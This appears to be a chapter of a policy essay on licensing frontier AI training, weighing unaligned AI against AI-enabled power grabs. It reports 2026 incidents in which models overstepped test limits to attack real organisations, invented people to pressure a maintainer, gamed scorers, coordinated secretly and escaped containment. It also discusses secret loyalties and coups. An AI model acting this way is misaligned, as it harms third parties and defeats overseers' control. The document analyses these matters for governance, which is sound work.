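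China seems to have different aims for AI than the United States. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. If so, China might give up less than the United States by accepting a limit at the frontier. But it might also see less need for a limit, and suspect that the real purpose was to preserve the American lead. Baker and colleagues note that lawmakers in both countries had already retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

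Smaller groups have made more progress, but only on voluntary measures. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The two countries own most of the world's AI chips.

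On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Nuclear diplomacy took much longer. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, count seven years from the first American plan for international control in 1946 to the speech that began serious talks. Governments then took three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and another year to bring it into force.

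A crisis could speed up cooperation. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated fairly quickly on nuclear risks, and under the later START treaties they accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. In 2024, Bernabei and colleagues thought the main obstacle to checking compute was political, not technological. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 suggest they were too optimistic about the technology. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement next year, they could send inspectors to each other's large data centres almost at once, but they would still have no reliable way to find the small ones.

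## What can go wrong when only a few may train

If inspectors could find even the small data centres, only a few permitted developers could train frontier AI. Premise 6 is that this restriction does less harm than it prevents. The permitted developers might build unaligned systems, or build aligned ones and use them to dominate everyone else. Precautions against one danger can increase the other, because a system that always obeys its owners is less likely to escape their control but more useful for seizing power.

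### Incidents at leading developers in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI would be strong candidates for any training licence. They had the two best scores in the AI Safety Index, and both can afford large safety teams. But the most serious alignment incidents known from 2026 involved their models.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In ten of those runs, AISI's *Incident Report* lists a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting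 harm in the real world, but warned that several attempts had only narrowly failed.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It gave the models internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards and did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible. But Mythos 5 behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

A kinder explanation is that the model thought everything was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the scenario. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent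 (AISI, 2026).

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

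*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises an outside investigation which found that 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test and had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They were also trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Großmann quotes one agent which recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

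OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company now attributes the attack to models using "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks. By that account the agents were unaligned, but cheating on a test is a much smaller goal than taking power, and the attack ended once OpenAI acted.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that somebody had taken over an internal system. They took it offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents broke out again. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face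 the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI announced stronger protections on 18 August. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on 20 September an agent with no permission to use the internet got past them and sent questions to a public chatbot. The known harm was slight, but the response failed too. 罗 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that monitors noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop required by the emergency plan did not happen. Staff were confused about whether to pause the run, and shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch.

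OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models until 1 October. By then it had disclosed dozens of other incidents. Kahn reports that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. According to 罗, the Australian case involved a system linked to the public health insurance scheme. It happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September, a delay the prime minister called unacceptable.

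### What the incidents imply about licences

Officials deciding on a training licence can examine an applicant's staff, money and plans. OpenAI had all of these in July, and its monitoring tools raised alarms. But in its daily work, it failed to recognise what the alarms meant and to stop a test that people wanted to finish. An official would probably have approved its August plan too, and the next escape happened a month later.

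Requiring permission to release models would have helped even less, because an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A training licence would have covered that model, but officials would have granted it before anyone could know how the model would behave. To prevent such incidents, an authority would have to supervise developers throughout training and be able to halt a run.

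OpenAI has since tightened its controls. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences, and the models still found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but every new model may find others, so approval of the defences against one model is weak evidence that they will hold against the next.

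None of this shows that the world would be safer with more developers. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies, and models other than OpenAI's also reached real systems during tests that summer. The fault therefore seems to come from methods that the whole industry uses, and a newcomer would probably use the same methods with fewer people watching. The companies that disclose least may also look safer than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic searched for incidents and announced them, but another developer may have reported none only because it hasn't looked.

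But outsiders played an important part. A volunteer maintainer stopped the malicious code, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew the cause. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the company investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face could therefore study the attack with a model that the attacking model's developer did not control. This is a reason to have several independent sources of capable models, but a weak reason to have many developers at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was only about as capable as a model OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

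### How a small group could seize power with AI

The danger from aligned systems is more speculative. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers, officials, engineers and police, any of whom may refuse or warn others. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

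If advanced AI could operate weapons, run ministries and plan operations as well as human experts, a leader would need far fewer people to seize power. Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a seizure of power easier.

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems built to obey that person, even when an order is illegal.
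- **Secret loyalty.** Someone with enough access to training could give a model a hidden allegiance that ordinary tests miss. If AI systems then build their successors, they could pass the allegiance on, and it could reach armies and ministries that bought the model in good faith.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could run huge numbers of copies, and use them to do further AI research and increase the lead.

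A group with these advantages might take over an automated army, build its own forces, or keep an elected leader in office while it weakens courts, elections and the press.

Perfectly obedient AI is dangerous because it lets a plot depend on fewer people. If a plot needs k people and each has a probability r of refusing and exposing it, the probability that it stays intact is (1 − r)^k. With 100 helpers who each have a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, that probability is 0.6 per cent. If obedient AI does the work of 95 of them, the probability rises to 77 per cent. These figures are invented, and real conspirators choose people they trust, but replacing people who can refuse still helps any plotter.

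The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. Davidson and colleagues propose rules that would apply even to the head of the company that built the model. Such a rule could be more reliable than human conscience, because every copy of the model would follow it. But the copies would also share any flaw, so one successful trick or secret round of retraining could make them all break the rule at once. It is also hard to specify which step a model should refuse when an elected leader dismantles democracy, because each step may be legal.

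Refusal also creates a risk for alignment, because a system that resists its owners' orders could resist a justified correction too. Developers could avoid this by building a system that declines to help with a forbidden act but never interferes when people shut it down or retrain it. They would still need to settle who may retrain it, and rules inside the model cannot do that.

The two dangers can also occur together. Someone who uses AI to overthrow a government has to give the AI great power quickly and cannot easily have others check what it does. If the system had hidden aims of its own, the coup would give it an opportunity to pursue them.

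Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. It would require AI that can reliably do long, open-ended tasks, which the models of 2026 do poorly, and armies that have automated enough of their force. But exclusive access already exists in a mild form. Leading developers keep their best models for internal use, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Limiting who may train would leave fewer developers able to match such a model.

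### The case for wide access

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing could bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of control fear, the people with full access to it will be far more powerful than everyone else, and such positions attract those who most want power. Spies or thieves may also copy a model, since it is just a file, and the public would then be the last to have it.

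Howard recommends regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving development open so that society can defend itself. He argues that if many people can study and use strong models, more of them will find flaws, build defences and notice abuse. He compares open development to extending literacy, education and the vote to more people, which elites resisted as too dangerous.

The argument works better for software than for engineered disease, because defenders can fix software flaws quickly. Howard also assumes that openness would keep power dispersed.

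An unregulated race might also concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that in a large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. It also acknowledges that bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors soon catch up.

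Whether openness would prevent this depends on the speed of progress. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best released closed models in early 2026. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. People with a four-month-old model might then be as badly outmatched as if they had no model at all. Even before that, a company that expected to win would have little reason to publish its best system. Howard's ideal would need a rule that forces the leaders to share, and that would require an authority with considerable power over them.

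### One project or several

A government that limits training still has to decide how many licences to grant. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several Western projects with a single one. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. An international project would be a third option. The table lists the main differences.

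| | Several competing licensees | One national project | One international project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Continues unless rules restrain it | Mostly ends at home, may intensify abroad | Mostly ends among members, continues with outsiders |
| Security | More systems to protect | Strong state protection, but a more valuable target | One valuable target, open to staff from many countries |
| Accountability | Rivals can expose one another | Depends on one country's institutions | Governments watch one another, but voters have little say |
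| Abuse | Rivals limit what one licensee can do | One leader could gain control | Harder for one leader to capture, and hardest to resist afterwards |

A merger would remove most of the racing between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling the companies' compute might give the United States a longer lead and more time for precautions. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and slowing down a project founded to beat China would be politically hard. Regulation could reduce racing between separate companies without these risks.

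A single project would not clearly be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to guard and the state's best protection, but it would attract more determined thieves, perhaps before its defences were ready. A government could instead require several companies to meet a high security standard and help them do so.

The difference in accountability is clearer. When several companies compete, each employs people who can recognise a rival's misconduct and have a reason to report it. The companies also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives the rest of society access to advanced AI. A single project could adopt similar arrangements, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access. But the people in charge could reverse such policies more easily than they could get rid of a competitor.

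A single project would also work closely with the government. In the United States, one president could then direct both the army and the only frontier AI. Anyone who wanted to give the AI a secret loyalty would have to corrupt only one training process, and few people outside the project would have the expertise to detect it.

An international project might avoid some of this. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* evaluates the idea and drafts a treaty for it, and Hadshar discusses the "Intelsat model" in a Forethought interview. Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of countries that jointly owned communications satellites and voted in proportion to their investment. This model would mean treating artificial general intelligence as shared commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon.

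The distribution of votes would decide whether such a project was international in practice. The United States held about 61 per cent of Intelsat at the start. That share would be enough to pass anything that needed a simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule the United States would need partners. It would be unlikely to give up its lead in AI without a strong voting position, yet other countries would gain little protection if that position let it decide alone. If China stayed outside the coalition, the race with China would also continue.

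To see how the two dangers trade off, suppose each permitted developer independently has a probability p of building a catastrophic unaligned system. Suppose also that the chance of someone using AI to seize power is 10 per cent divided by the number of developers, so it is 5 per cent with two and 1 per cent with ten. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster.

| Each developer's chance of failure | One developer | Two | Five | Ten |
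|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 2% | 12% | 9% | 11% | 19% |
| 10% | 19% | 23% | 42% | 65% |

Of the numbers of licensees in the table, five is the safest if developers are very reliable, two if they are moderately reliable, and one if they often fail. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Two licensees owned by friends or controlled by the same president would give much less protection than the table assumes. Still, better alignment strengthens the case for more licensees. While alignment is poor, the safest number of frontier developers may be zero, as those who want a halt argue.

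### Influence over the rules

Companies that hold licences will put pressure on the regulator that grants them. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry coming to control its regulator. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to capture because the companies have most of the experts, know their own models best and can offer officials well-paid jobs.

Regulatory capture could produce rules that keep competitors out. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Capture could also produce rules too weak to restrain the companies already inside. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the second case, since it would create no licence but would make it hard to block a model.

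罗 points out that the companies calling for a slowdown are the leading ones. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed resident outside monitors and mandatory checkpoints for American frontier companies, and raised the possibility of limits on training compute. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. 罗 accepts that the incidents were real and the warnings are sincere, but argues that genuine warnings should lead to rules that treat everyone alike. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the frontier companies had signed a joint letter about pacing, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

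Self-interest does not make the proposal wrong. A company that feared disaster and one that wanted to protect its lead might both ask for limits on compute. Their proposals would differ in the details, so a legislator could check whether the company accepts limits on its own largest runs, lets somebody else choose its auditors and supports a route for new applicants. High training costs already keep out most competitors, so a licence would matter most to the few well-funded companies just behind the leaders.

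Outside researchers could lose more than would-be competitors would. Few of them could ever train a frontier model, but they need access to strong ones to find flaws and check companies' claims. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that researchers lost their limited access to an OpenAI security programme during the summer. Any company might have good reasons to restrict access after an attack. But if only two companies may train frontier models, a researcher refused by both cannot get access elsewhere.

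### Testing the safeguards

Advocates of control usually answer that law can also restrain the few who are allowed to train. Their proposals would limit the scope of the controls, divide authority, require independent audits, open compute to the public and make permissions expire.

A law could restrict the authority to very large training runs and forbid it to decide what models say or who may use smaller ones. But officials may stretch even narrow powers. In June 2026, for example, the administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. As algorithms improve, the same dangerous capability will also take less computing power to reach. To keep covering it, the authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring ever smaller developers under its control. Keeping the threshold fixed would protect their liberty, but the law would gradually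 stop protecting against the danger.

The law could also limit what a permitted project may do. Forethought suggests restricting a central project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits would make it harder to turn a technical lead into political influence, but they would not prevent a coup by people already in government.

A training run could require approval from several bodies, such as a regulator, a court and a committee of the legislature. If an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of controlling each of three bodies, and the chances are independent, its chance of controlling all three is only 0.8 per cent. If one president appoints them all, that chance could be close to 20 per cent. Requiring several approvals also means that more sound applications are refused. If each body independently refuses one sound application in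 ten, together they refuse about 27 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues would divide access to the systems as well as authority over them. Several independent institutions would have access to the strongest capabilities, and an army would buy its AI from more than one supplier. This addresses their third condition directly, but it gives thieves more places to steal from.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far of an independent audit. Two people from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and a contractor from Redwood Research (a safety laboratory) wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

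But OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and June and the week when the company did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI covered those periods in its own report. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. An auditor with a legal right to choose the dates and question the managers would not have needed help from attorneys general.

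An auditor also needs tools that do not depend on the company. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. There is no sign that Claude hid anything, but an outside auditor looking for secret loyalties would want to use a different developer's model, and none would exist if there were only one project.

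Governments can give universities and small companies time on public AI clusters. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need nearly two years to complete the example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would not create new frontier developers. Researchers would still find it very useful for experiments on smaller models, and it could generate hundreds of answers a second from a large open-weight model. Anyone who used a public cluster big enough for frontier training for that purpose would need a licence like any other developer. Public compute therefore preserves outside expertise but does little to offset the licensees' power, and researchers would still need a right to examine the frontier models.

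Short-term licences suit a technology that changes quickly, and they let officials consider how a developer's models have behaved since the last approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for "recurrent authorization" on similar grounds. Anthropic had reviewed an earlier Mythos model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that wider use.

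Frequent renewal gives officials more power over developers. A company that needs permission every six months will hesitate to criticise the government. Legislators could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for renewal and making the authority defend any refusal quickly in court.

The law that creates the authority could also expire unless the legislature renews it. Expiry dates on emergency powers have a mixed record. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to end after four years, then made most of them permanent and extended the rest until 2020. An expiry date at least forces a public vote, but it can end the arrangement only while the legislature and the courts can still make the licensees obey. For that reason, Forethought considers rival projects a stronger protection than any rule written for a single project.
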